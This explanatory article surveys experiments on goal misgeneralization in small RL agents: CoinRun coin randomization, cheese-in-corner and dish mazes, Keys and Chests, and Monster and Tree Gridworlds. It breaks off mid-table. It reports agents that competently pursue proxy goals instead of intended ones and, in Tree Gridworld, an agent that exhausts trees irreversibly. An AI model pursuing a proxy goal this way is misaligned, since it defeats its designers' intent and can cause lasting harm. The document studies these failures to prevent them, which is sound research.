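# How training diversity affects goal misgeneralization

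## What makes a training goal ambiguous?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a machine-learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended, even though the training reward was correct. It can happen when two goals require the same behaviour in nearly all of the training data. Training then gives little reason to favour one goal over the other, and a system that has learned the wrong one looks fine until it meets a situation where the goals conflict. An obvious remedy is to include such situations in the training data. Since 2022, researchers have run a small number of experiments on how many are needed and why the number differs between tasks. Nearly all of these experiments use small agents in simple video games and grid-shaped mazes.

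### Agents, rewards and levels

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* learns by trial and error to act in an *environment*. In the standard setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent makes an observation at each step and uses its *policy* to choose an action based on its observations so far. A *reward* function assigns a number to the outcome of each step. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over time, and *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected return.

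With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 that arrives on the agent's *d*th step adds γ^(*d*−1) to the return. If γ is 0.99, a reward ten steps away adds about 0.91 and one thirty steps away adds about 0.75, so the best policy takes the shortest path to the reward.

A *level* is one generated instance of an environment, such as a maze with particular walls, a starting point and object positions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments in which an algorithm produces a nearly endless supply of randomized levels, so an agent cannot do well across them by memorizing a few.

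### The mouse and the cheese

Suppose a mouse learns to run mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else. The walls change from level to level, but the cheese is always in the same corner. After enough training, the mouse runs straight to the cheese in mazes it has never seen. It could have learned "go to the cheese", the intended goal, or "go to the corner", a proxy goal. In every training maze, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so both goals lead to the same return, and more mazes of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

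Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task on a 13-by-13 grid with the cheese in the top left. They credit Evan Hubinger with proposing in 2019 that a navigation task could provoke the failure. Hubinger's sketch reversed the roles of object and location. The intended goal was to reach the end of the maze, and the proxy was a green arrow that marked the end during training. The training mazes would give no evidence of which goal the designer intended.

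A trained network may not have a single goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from Langosco and colleagues that was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese diverges from the path to the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted with 82% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. So learning a proxy goal, such as going to the corner, is often a matter of degree, and whether the network follows it depends on the maze.

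### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the one it was trained on. To make "capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent was pursuing a goal, or that it was following an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it. They average the path's probability over many candidate goals for the first explanation and over many such rules for the second. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-based explanation than under the other.

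On a small grid, researchers could compute both sides. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that paths running directly to the goal's former location were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers mostly watch where the agent goes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. A system misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new situation, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. It counts as capable if a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

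"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" describes an example with Gopher, a large language model. The prompt contained ten dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. These dialogues fit two goals equally well, "ask for the values you lack" and "ask at least one question". Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before it gave an answer.

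The definitions differ on which capabilities the agent must have. A mouse might be able to run to any corner of a maze but unable, even after some tuning, to find cheese in the middle. Its behavior could count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, in which the agent stops acting competently.

"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" shows both kinds of failure in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy,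 which is goal misgeneralization. The distinction matters mainly because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that loses its competence.

Some agents seem to pursue goals even outside their training conditions, at least in mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then put them in mazes with pairs of objects they had not had to choose between in training. For each agent, they fitted a single score for every object. The scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Nothing in the training reward required the agents to be this consistent.

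A wrong reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. If the designer had rewarded the mouse for standing in the corner, a mouse that stood there would be doing what the reward function specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such cases "goal misspecification" and distinguishes them from goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues tell the two apart by how well the agent scores on its training reward. Behaviour that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The feedback in the mouse's training was correct, but there was too little of it in the places where it would have mattered.

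### Skills and proxies

Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward.

Goal misgeneralization requires robust skills. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent on the first several, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A mouse trained this way would lack the skill to pursue even the wrong goal. It would get lost, which is a capability failure.

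Whether more diversity helps prevent goal misgeneralization depends on what varies. Varying the walls teaches the mouse to navigate, which makes goal misgeneralization possible, while varying the cheese's position works against it by breaking the link between the cheese and the corner.

Both prerequisites are easy to meet, because almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. But meeting them doesn't guarantee goal misgeneralization, since the mouse may still learn to go to the cheese. Which goal it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method, meaning their tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others.

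### Disambiguating levels

To say how ambiguous a training set is, one needs a way to sort its levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues supply one. Write *R* for the intended goal, *R′* for the proxy, and V_R(π, θ) for the return that policy π can expect in level θ when *R* supplies the rewards. A level is *non-disambiguating* (their word is "non-distinguishing") if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

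$$\arg\max_{\pi} V_{R'}(\pi,\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V_{R}(\pi,\theta)$$

It is *disambiguating* by a margin *C* ≥ 0 if some policy π that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

$$\max_{\pi'} V_{R}(\pi',\theta) - V_{R}(\pi,\theta) > C$$

The shortfall on the left is the policy's *regret* in that level. When *C* is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger *C*, there can be levels in between, where pursuing the proxy leads to some regret but not much.

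Three mazes show how the definitions work, with γ at 0.99 and any reachable cheese ten steps from the mouse.

| Maze | Best possible return from cheese | Return of a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.91 | 0.91 | Non-disambiguating |
| Cheese in the middle, corner also reachable | 0.91 | 0 | Disambiguating |
| Cheese in the middle, behind walls on all sides | 0 | 0 | Non-disambiguating |

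The maze with the walled-in cheese does not make the goal less ambiguous, even though the cheese is away from the corner, because every policy gets zero reward there and training has nothing to reinforce. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues place the cheese at random, it is unreachable in about 7% of mazes. They count every maze with cheese outside the corner as disambiguating, so their figures slightly overstate how much useful data the agent gets.

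A level counts as disambiguating if at least one proxy-optimal policy does badly on it, even if others do well. For example, a mouse could satisfy the proxy by running to the corner and then fetch the cheese from the middle of the maze, losing only a little reward to discounting. Training on disambiguating levels can therefore penalize the proxy, but how strongly depends on what the mouse does in those levels.

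The disambiguating fraction, α, is the share of training levels that are disambiguating. Abdel Sadek and colleagues control it with two level generators, one for each class, and draw from the disambiguating one with probability α. They write β for the corresponding share after deployment. The worrying case is an α near 0 with a β near 1, where the mouse rarely sees displaced cheese in training but almost always sees it after deployment. At α = 0, the goals can be ambiguous in the strict sense used in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which means they have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation.

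All of this assumes that the reward is reliable in the disambiguating levels. That is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach the cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that in practice, reward functions may go wrong in these corner cases.

### Three meanings of "diversity"

"Diverse training data" can mean at least three things in this literature, and it is easy to change one while leaving the others alone.

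Training diversity can mean the *number of levels*. Cobbe and colleagues varied this number from 100 to 100,000 and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on familiar ones. But even a million mazes with different wall layouts have an α of 0 if the cheese is always in the corner.

It can mean the *disambiguating fraction*, α. Two training sets of the same size can differ in it completely.

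Training diversity can also mean the *spread of the goal's position*. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region in the upper right of the maze where the cheese could appear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar within their disambiguating levels, which let them set spread and α separately. A small spread can still give a high α. For example, if the cheese is placed at random within a 2-by-2 block at the corner, it misses the exact corner in about three mazes out of four, so α for the proxy "go to the corner" is high. Yet "go to the corner and look around" would still do nearly as well as going to the cheese. Widening the spread a little can therefore rule out one proxy without ruling out a similar one.

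### Reading a dose-response curve

Pharmacologists use dose-response curves to show how an organism's reaction changes with the amount of a drug, and the same kind of plot suits this problem. The dose is α, usually plotted on a logarithmic scale because the interesting values run from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. The response is how well the agent pursues the intended goal on disambiguating levels. Each point comes from agents trained from scratch at that dose. If more disambiguating data helps, the curve rises, and the practical question is where it starts to rise and how steeply. Strictly, α is more like a concentration than an amount, because training for twice as long doubles the number of disambiguating levels the agent sees but doesn't change α.

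A mouse that ignores the cheese will sometimes run into it by accident, so the bottom of the curve is above zero. Some test mazes have no solution, so the highest achievable score is below perfect, and agents trained only on disambiguating levels give a better idea of what it is. A low score could also come from a capability failure. To check for that, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how well their agents did on ordinary levels and how often they achieved the proxy goal on disambiguating ones. An agent that does well on both measures but misses the cheese has misgeneralized its goal.

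Langosco and colleagues plotted the first curve of this kind for CoinRun, a Procgen platform game with a coin instead of cheese. They found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels.

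## How little coin randomization was enough in CoinRun?

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past lava, monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the right end. Some levels are much harder than others. Each attempt at a level, called an episode, ends when the agent touches the coin, when an obstacle kills it, or after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not trained on.

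In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The intended goal is "get the coin" and the obvious proxy is "go right". As long as the coin is against the right-hand wall, an agent that runs right and stays alive earns the full reward every time.

When they tested such an agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *coinrun videos*, a page of randomly selected recordings from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, shows another agent doing the same. It dodges the monsters, reaches the end and stays there without reward until time runs out. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe a level where their agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

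### Training with some of the coins moved

To see how stable this failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with a different probability that a training level had a randomly placed coin. In the other training levels, the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Their plot covers probabilities from 0 to 20%.

Their standard training runs used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The network saw only the current frame and had no memory of earlier ones. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The conference version of the paper describes the misgeneralization in its experiments as consistent across ten random seeds, meaning ten training runs that differ only in their random choices. This is good evidence that the result for the agent trained on fixed coins was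 not a fluke, but it does not establish that each point on the curve averages ten runs.

For every agent they plotted how often two things happened:

- *Capability failure*: the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured this on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the agent misses the coin and goes to the end of the level. They measured this on test levels, where the coin is always in a random place.

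The two rates come from different sets of levels, so they cannot be added together, and subtracting them from 100% does not give the share of coins collected. An agent that falls into lava partway through a test level has neither collected the coin nor misgeneralized its goal by this measure. The misgeneralization rate can therefore fall either because the agent goes for the coin more often or because it dies more often before reaching the end. The capability curve can only partly check for the second explanation. It would show if the agent had become worse at the game in general, but not if it died only when the coin was in an awkward spot.

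### Collecting coins by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still collect many of them, because a CoinRun level is essentially a corridor. To get from one end to the other, the agent must pass the coin's horizontal position. It misses the coin only if it is above or below the coin at that moment, for example while jumping over a monster. In a maze, by contrast, the path to the corner leaves out most of the squares where the cheese might be.

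To measure the size of this effect, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent using Langosco and colleagues' recipe, with the coin always at the right, then ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

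The gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be sampling noise with 50,000 levels, but it isn't evidence that the trained agent seeks the coin. Unlike the crude policy, the agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it survives long enough to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the whole gap, and when they watched the agent play, it did not seek out the coin.

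The score also has a low ceiling in practice. Even an agent redirected towards the coin with the paper's own method, ACE, collected only 71.70% of coins. An agent that ignores the coin therefore scores only about 13 points lower than one that pursues it with some success, so a raw count of coins is a poor guide to what an agent is pursuing.

Langosco and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a baseline to their plot. The baseline is how often a "fully misgeneralizing" agent would miss the coin, which they worked out from how often an agent would capture the coin if it were invisible. A misgeneralization rate at the baseline means seeing the coin makes no difference to the agent, while a rate well below it suggests the agent is responding to the coin.

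Even the agent trained with no randomization had a misgeneralization rate below the baseline. It may have learned a weak attraction to the coin alongside its habit of going right. Or it may sometimes have died on the test levels, which would lower the rate without any attraction to the coin.

Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their own agent, which was also trained with the coin fixed at the end. It earned nearly the same reward on test levels whether the coin was visible or invisible. Because the agent and its skills were the same in both conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the coin, which was close to zero. Langosco and colleagues' agent was trained with a different algorithm and network, and the coin may have influenced it slightly more.

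In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early forum write-up of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) examined a CoinRun network's estimate of future reward. During one run on a test level, the estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it was near the coin. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate also responded to the coin.

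They also used a technique that highlights which parts of the image raise the estimate. It had highlighted the coin in ordinary levels but generally did not once the coin had moved. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen paper, pointed out in the comments that the network had trained on the original CoinRun while the test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so part of the change may have been unrelated to the coin's position. The estimate also does not determine the agent's actions, so an agent can value one thing by this measure and walk towards another.

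### The drop at 2%

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels sharply reduced the misgeneralization rate. Langosco and colleagues do not give the exact rates in their text, but adamShimi, a reader of the forum post, took the early version of the plot to show that 2% had cut the failures to about a third. Larger shares reduced them further, so 2% was enough for most of the improvement but did not eliminate the problem.

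The smallest nonzero share reported is 2%, and the curve is steepest between 0 and 2%. The rate might fall gradually over that range, or it might drop sharply once one level in a thousand is randomized and then level off. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases. The results support an upper bound of 2% on the share needed for a large improvement in this game, with this algorithm and this amount of training. They do not show that 2% is a threshold, and later experiments in mazes found that agents could need considerably more.

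Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels still showed the agent many randomly placed coins. Two percent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps of training contain at least 200,000 episodes, and at least 4,000 or so of them had a randomly placed coin. The real number is probably much higher, because a successful episode ends as soon as the agent touches the coin.

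On the other hand, the agent could learn little from many of those encounters. If Armstrong and colleagues' figure is a fair guide, an agent that simply runs right would still collect the coin in nearly 60% of the randomized levels, and so be rewarded for following the proxy. It would go unrewarded in the remaining 41%, in some cases because it died and not because it missed the coin. Forty-one percent of 2% is about 0.8%, so by this rough estimate the agent would miss its reward by going right in fewer than one training level in a hundred. That was still enough to change what most of its behaviour was aimed at.

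The estimate combines two experiments and is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' plot, and that one of Langosco's group confirmed the earlier paper had used a different baseline. The 59.13% from Armstrong and colleagues therefore does not belong on the earlier paper's curve.

The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common in the early plot as the share of random coins grew. He guessed that a few displaced coins might show the agent that running right is not always best without giving it enough practice at anything more complicated. Nobody in the thread tested the idea. It is also unclear how far his observation applies to the published result, since the forum post describes running all the agents on randomized levels, whereas the paper measured capability failures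 on training levels. If the effect is real, part of the fall in goal misgeneralization came with a loss of competence, and a designer would want to see both failure rates before choosing a share of random coins.

He also asked whether the levels with random coins were scattered through training or grouped at its start or end. Grouping them at the end would have been closer to retraining a finished agent than to diversifying its training. The published axis label gives a probability for each level, which implies that they were scattered.

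### Coins near the end of the level

In another version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues drew the coin's horizontal position in every level uniformly from a chosen range, in steps of 10% of the level's length. They then dropped the coin from that position until it landed on something solid. One agent trained with the coin always at the far end, and others trained with ranges that extended further back towards the start. They tested each agent on each of the ranges.

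The agent trained with a fixed coin went to the end of the level, as before. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere, even where it had never seen one. The recordings on *coinrun videos* show the same difference, and the second agent still dodges obstacles well.

The 20% here is a range of positions, while the 2% in Langosco and colleagues' experiment is a share of levels, so the 20% result does not mean that this agent needed ten times as much randomization. If the range includes both of its ends, the coin could appear 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, each equally often, which puts it short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. Shah and colleagues moved the coin in a far larger share of levels than 2%, but over a much smaller range of positions, since Langosco and colleagues' displaced coins could appear in any reachable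 place.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Share of training levels with a randomly placed coin | Range of positions the coin could take |
| Notable setting | 2% of levels | Rightmost 20% of each level |
| Training levels with the coin away from the end | About 2% | About two-thirds |
| Where those coins were | Anywhere reachable | Near the end |
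| Result with coins anywhere | Far less goal misgeneralization | Agent collects the coin wherever it is |
| Algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Number of training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Memory of earlier frames | No | Yes |

The two results also require different things of the agent. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the randomized training levels were of the same kind as the test levels. They acknowledge that this is an exception, since they usually test agents only in conditions the agents never met in training. Their agents had to learn from rare examples, but those examples covered the whole range of situations in the test.

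Shah and colleagues' agent had plenty of training examples, but none with the coin in the first four-fifths of the level. It could have learned to run to the last stretch and then look for the coin, which would have earned just as much in training but taken it past most of the coins in the test levels. Instead, it learned something closer to the intended goal. A possible reason is that "go to the coin when it is in view" is a simpler rule than one that also tracks how far along the level the agent is. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the result might not hold in a task where the position-based rule is easier to learn.

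The study is a fairly thorough replication. The team averaged its results over 10 random seeds and evaluated each trained agent on 1,000 episodes, using levels that had not appeared in training. For each seed, they reported scores for the version of the network that had earned the highest average reward in periodic evaluations during training, which was not necessarily the last one.

V-MPO belongs to a different family of training algorithms from PPO, and the network trained with it had a memory. In both setups, always placing the coin at the end of the level produced an agent that ignored it, and moving the coin around in training largely solved the problem. Neither finding is therefore likely to be specific to one algorithm. The number of training levels also differed by a factor of a thousand, and even about 100 million levels with the coin in the same place produced an agent that ran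 to the wall.

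## When did disambiguating levels fail to correct the goal?

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement, but similar percentages have failed in mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three small gridworlds, varying the share of disambiguating levels (α) from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the three, agents kept pursuing the proxy until α reached about 10%.

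### Three gridworlds

All three games take place on a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The agent is a mouse that sees the whole grid, moves one square at a time and has at most 128 steps per episode.

In *Cheese in the Corner*, the task described earlier, the cheese is normally in the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the maze also contains a dish, and the cheese normally sits on it. Touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that runs to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere gets no reward.

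In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse picks up keys by walking over them, and each key opens one chest. Only chests give a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth having. Disambiguating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the mouse needs only 3 keys and wastes time if it detours to fetch more. Under the proxy goal, keys are valuable in themselves.

Langosco and colleagues had already seen this proxy in their version of the game. They trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

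| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Disambiguating levels | Training steps | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 200 million | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 200 million | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million | About 10% |

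These figures are for domain randomization, the standard method, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, as in CoinRun. Before each update, they generated a new batch of levels, drawing each level from the disambiguating generator with probability α. After training, they tested each agent on 256 disambiguating levels. They also trained baseline agents with α set to 0 and 1.

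The thresholds are approximate. The highest α tested below 100% was 10%, so for Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests the result is that agents did well at the top of the range and badly lower down. Levels are also sorted less precisely in Keys and Chests than in the cheese games. For example, if all ten keys lie along the best route between the chests, the mouse can collect them without a detour.

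Agents that failed had still seen many disambiguating levels. Each update used 128 steps from each of 256 parallel copies of the game. If every copy got one new maze per update, 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million mazes. At an α of 1%, roughly 16,000 of those were disambiguating, which was too few to correct the goal in Cheese in the Corner. The CoinRun agent improved greatly with only about 2,000 different levels in which the coin had moved, although it could replay each one many times.

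The number of examples therefore cannot be the only factor. Training for longer, which adds examples without changing α, helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish. The team's results also agree with a theorem in the same paper that an agent can come close to the best possible training score while ignoring disambiguating levels, if they are rare enough.

### Checking for incompetence

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the two checks for capability failure described earlier. On ordinary levels, agents in both cheese games did well at every value of α. Agents in Keys and Chests also did well, except those trained at an α of 1, which had never seen a level with few keys and many chests. Disambiguating levels therefore cannot always replace ordinary ones.

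Next, the team scored the agents on the proxy goal in disambiguating levels. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent got a point for its first visit to the corner, and in Cheese on a Dish it got one for reaching the dish. None of the agents had trained on these rewards. Proxy scores were high where true scores were low, and fell as true scores rose. Most of the agents that missed the cheese could still navigate, but they went to the corner or the dish instead.

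This evidence is strongest for Cheese on a Dish, since a mouse cannot reach the dish and then go back for the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could earn both scores by visiting the corner before the cheese, but if many agents had done that, the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions.

The check is weaker in Keys and Chests, where the proxy is hard to write down as a reward. The team instead measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Disambiguating levels have only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably collected too many. But a mouse that was bad at finding chests would also accumulate many keys. The mouse's good performance on ordinary levels only partly rules out this explanation, because chests are much easier to find when there are ten of them.

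### Cheese that moves, but not far

In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was rarely outside the corner, but when it was, it could be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues instead often placed the cheese away from the exact corner, but always within a square region around it. They trained separate agents with regions from 1 to 16 squares wide.

Langosco and colleagues tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents did better if the cheese had been placed in a larger region around one corner during training, but they continued to use location as a proxy until that region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese would be.

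This is less surprising if the agent learned the similar proxy mentioned earlier, "go to the corner and look around", which works well while the region is small. As the region grows, that strategy becomes less useful because the mouse needs to know where in the region to go.

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied in detail was trained with cheese placed in a 5-by-5 region, yet it missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mazes fit on a grid 25 squares wide, so that region covers the last fifth in each direction. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues placed coins in the last fifth of the CoinRun level, their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

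The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance. In a maze, cheese on the other side of a wall can be a long walk away. Seeing cheese nearby therefore seems to have drawn the agent, whatever the length of the route. These patterns mostly held in more than a dozen networks trained with regions of different sizes.

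The network had learned to locate the cheese and sometimes used that information, so failing to notice distant cheese does not fully explain its errors. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, or sets of internal signals laid out like a map, that tracked the cheese's location. They replaced the signals in these channels with signals from another maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

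Abdel Sadek and colleagues also limited where the displaced cheese could go in Cheese in the Corner. In disambiguating levels, they placed the cheese within a *c* by *c* block of squares at the corner. They varied *c* and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained by domain randomization scored poorly at every block size, although adversarial selection of levels helped in some cases.

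The test was probably too hard to show whether the spread of positions matters. When *c* is 13, the block fills the maze and the setup is the same as in the main experiment, so a low score there means displaced cheese was too rare for even the widest spread to help. To measure the effect of spread, researchers would need to set α high enough for agents to succeed when the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, then shrink the block until they fail.

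### Blind spots

An agent's average score can hide the places where it fails. To find them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese on a different square in each. They ran agents through all 122 and coloured each square on a map by how well the agent did when the cheese was there.

Agents trained with a higher α generally succeeded on more of the squares. The change was gradual, and some agents had *blind spots*, places where they did badly even though they could find the cheese elsewhere. An agent can therefore respond to displaced cheese in part of the maze and still follow the proxy in the rest.

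The maps are mainly illustrative because they cover one wall layout and show only the first of eight training runs for each setup. Some squares may also be walled off from the mouse, and every agent would fail on those. A square is informative only if some agents succeed on it and others fail.

An experiment on a simpler maze suggests one way that blind spots could arise. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, removed the inner walls from Cheese in the Corner and trained agents with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. They found that the agents' behaviour changed in fairly sudden steps. In one run, where the cheese was placed at random in about two-thirds of episodes, the agent went through three stages:

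1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It still headed for the top left, but chose a route through the cheese if the cheese was on the way.
3. It went directly to the cheese.

An agent in the second stage has learned something about cheese, but it misses any cheese that is below it or to its right. If the agent and the cheese are each equally likely to start on any square, the agent can collect the cheese on its way to the corner only about 29% of the time.

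Elliott and colleagues point out that more disambiguating levels give the agent more to gain by leaving the early stages. But even in this run, where most levels had randomly placed cheese, the agent first learned to seek the corner. Stopping training then would have left it with the wrong goal, even though α was far above 10%. Their maze has no inner walls and their algorithm is different, so the same stages may not explain the blind spots in the original maps. Still, the effect of a given share of disambiguating levels is hard to interpret without knowing how long training lasted.

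### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Disambiguating experience can also be missing from part of an episode. Shah and colleagues showed this with *Monster Gridworld*, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five apples and five shields. The agent gains 1 reward for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

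One set of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and was tested on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does nearly as well in training as one that prefers them only when it needs protection. Later in a long episode, a competent agent has often destroyed all the monsters, which leaves it in a situation it rarely or never saw in training.

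In these longer episodes, the agents trained on 25 steps kept pursuing shields, and collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They still pursued apples to some extent, so their goal was somewhere between the intended one and "always prefer shields".

The agents ate some apples and got a reward each time, but never got one for picking up a shield, so the training rewards contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. However, the agents had little to gain from acting on that information in the first 25 steps, when shields were useful. A designer who checked only whether the reward distinguished apples from shields would have missed this problem.

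Training on 100-step episodes fixed the misgeneralization. Those agents behaved almost identically to the ones trained on 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The longer episodes gave them experience without monsters, when chasing shields meant missing apples.

Insufficient training probably does not explain the failure. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, 15 times as many as in the two cheese games, and its performance had stopped improving by then. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and worst, and tested each of the remaining eight on 100 episodes. They did not report how often the 25-step agents encountered a grid without monsters, so there is no value of α to compare with the mazes. The experiment also changed two things at once, because longer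 episodes contain both more monster-free steps and a longer stretch of them.

In another of their experiments, *Tree Gridworld*, the agent eventually got the missing experience without any change to the training setup. It earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when there were fewer of them. Training was not divided into episodes, so the effects of its chopping persisted. While the agent was unskilled, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. After that, it finally learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce.

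That agent corrected its goal because a few trees could still grow back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good. Experience that distinguishes two goals is of little use if the agent gets it only after doing irreversible damage.

### Why 2% in CoinRun but 10% in the mazes?

Part of the gap may come from different standards of success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say 2% prevented goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues say only that it greatly improved matters and that more randomization helped further. The 10% figure for Cheese in the Corner is roughly the share at which agents did well when the cheese was moved. That figure might be lower if a large but incomplete improvement counted as success. The true gap could also be larger, because 2% was the smallest nonzero share tried in CoinRun.

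Several features of the training were the same or similar. Both teams used PPO for 200 million steps, the same discount factor of 0.999, and networks of the same general design with no memory. These features can't explain the gap on their own. But the two setups differed in many other ways:

| | CoinRun | Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|---|
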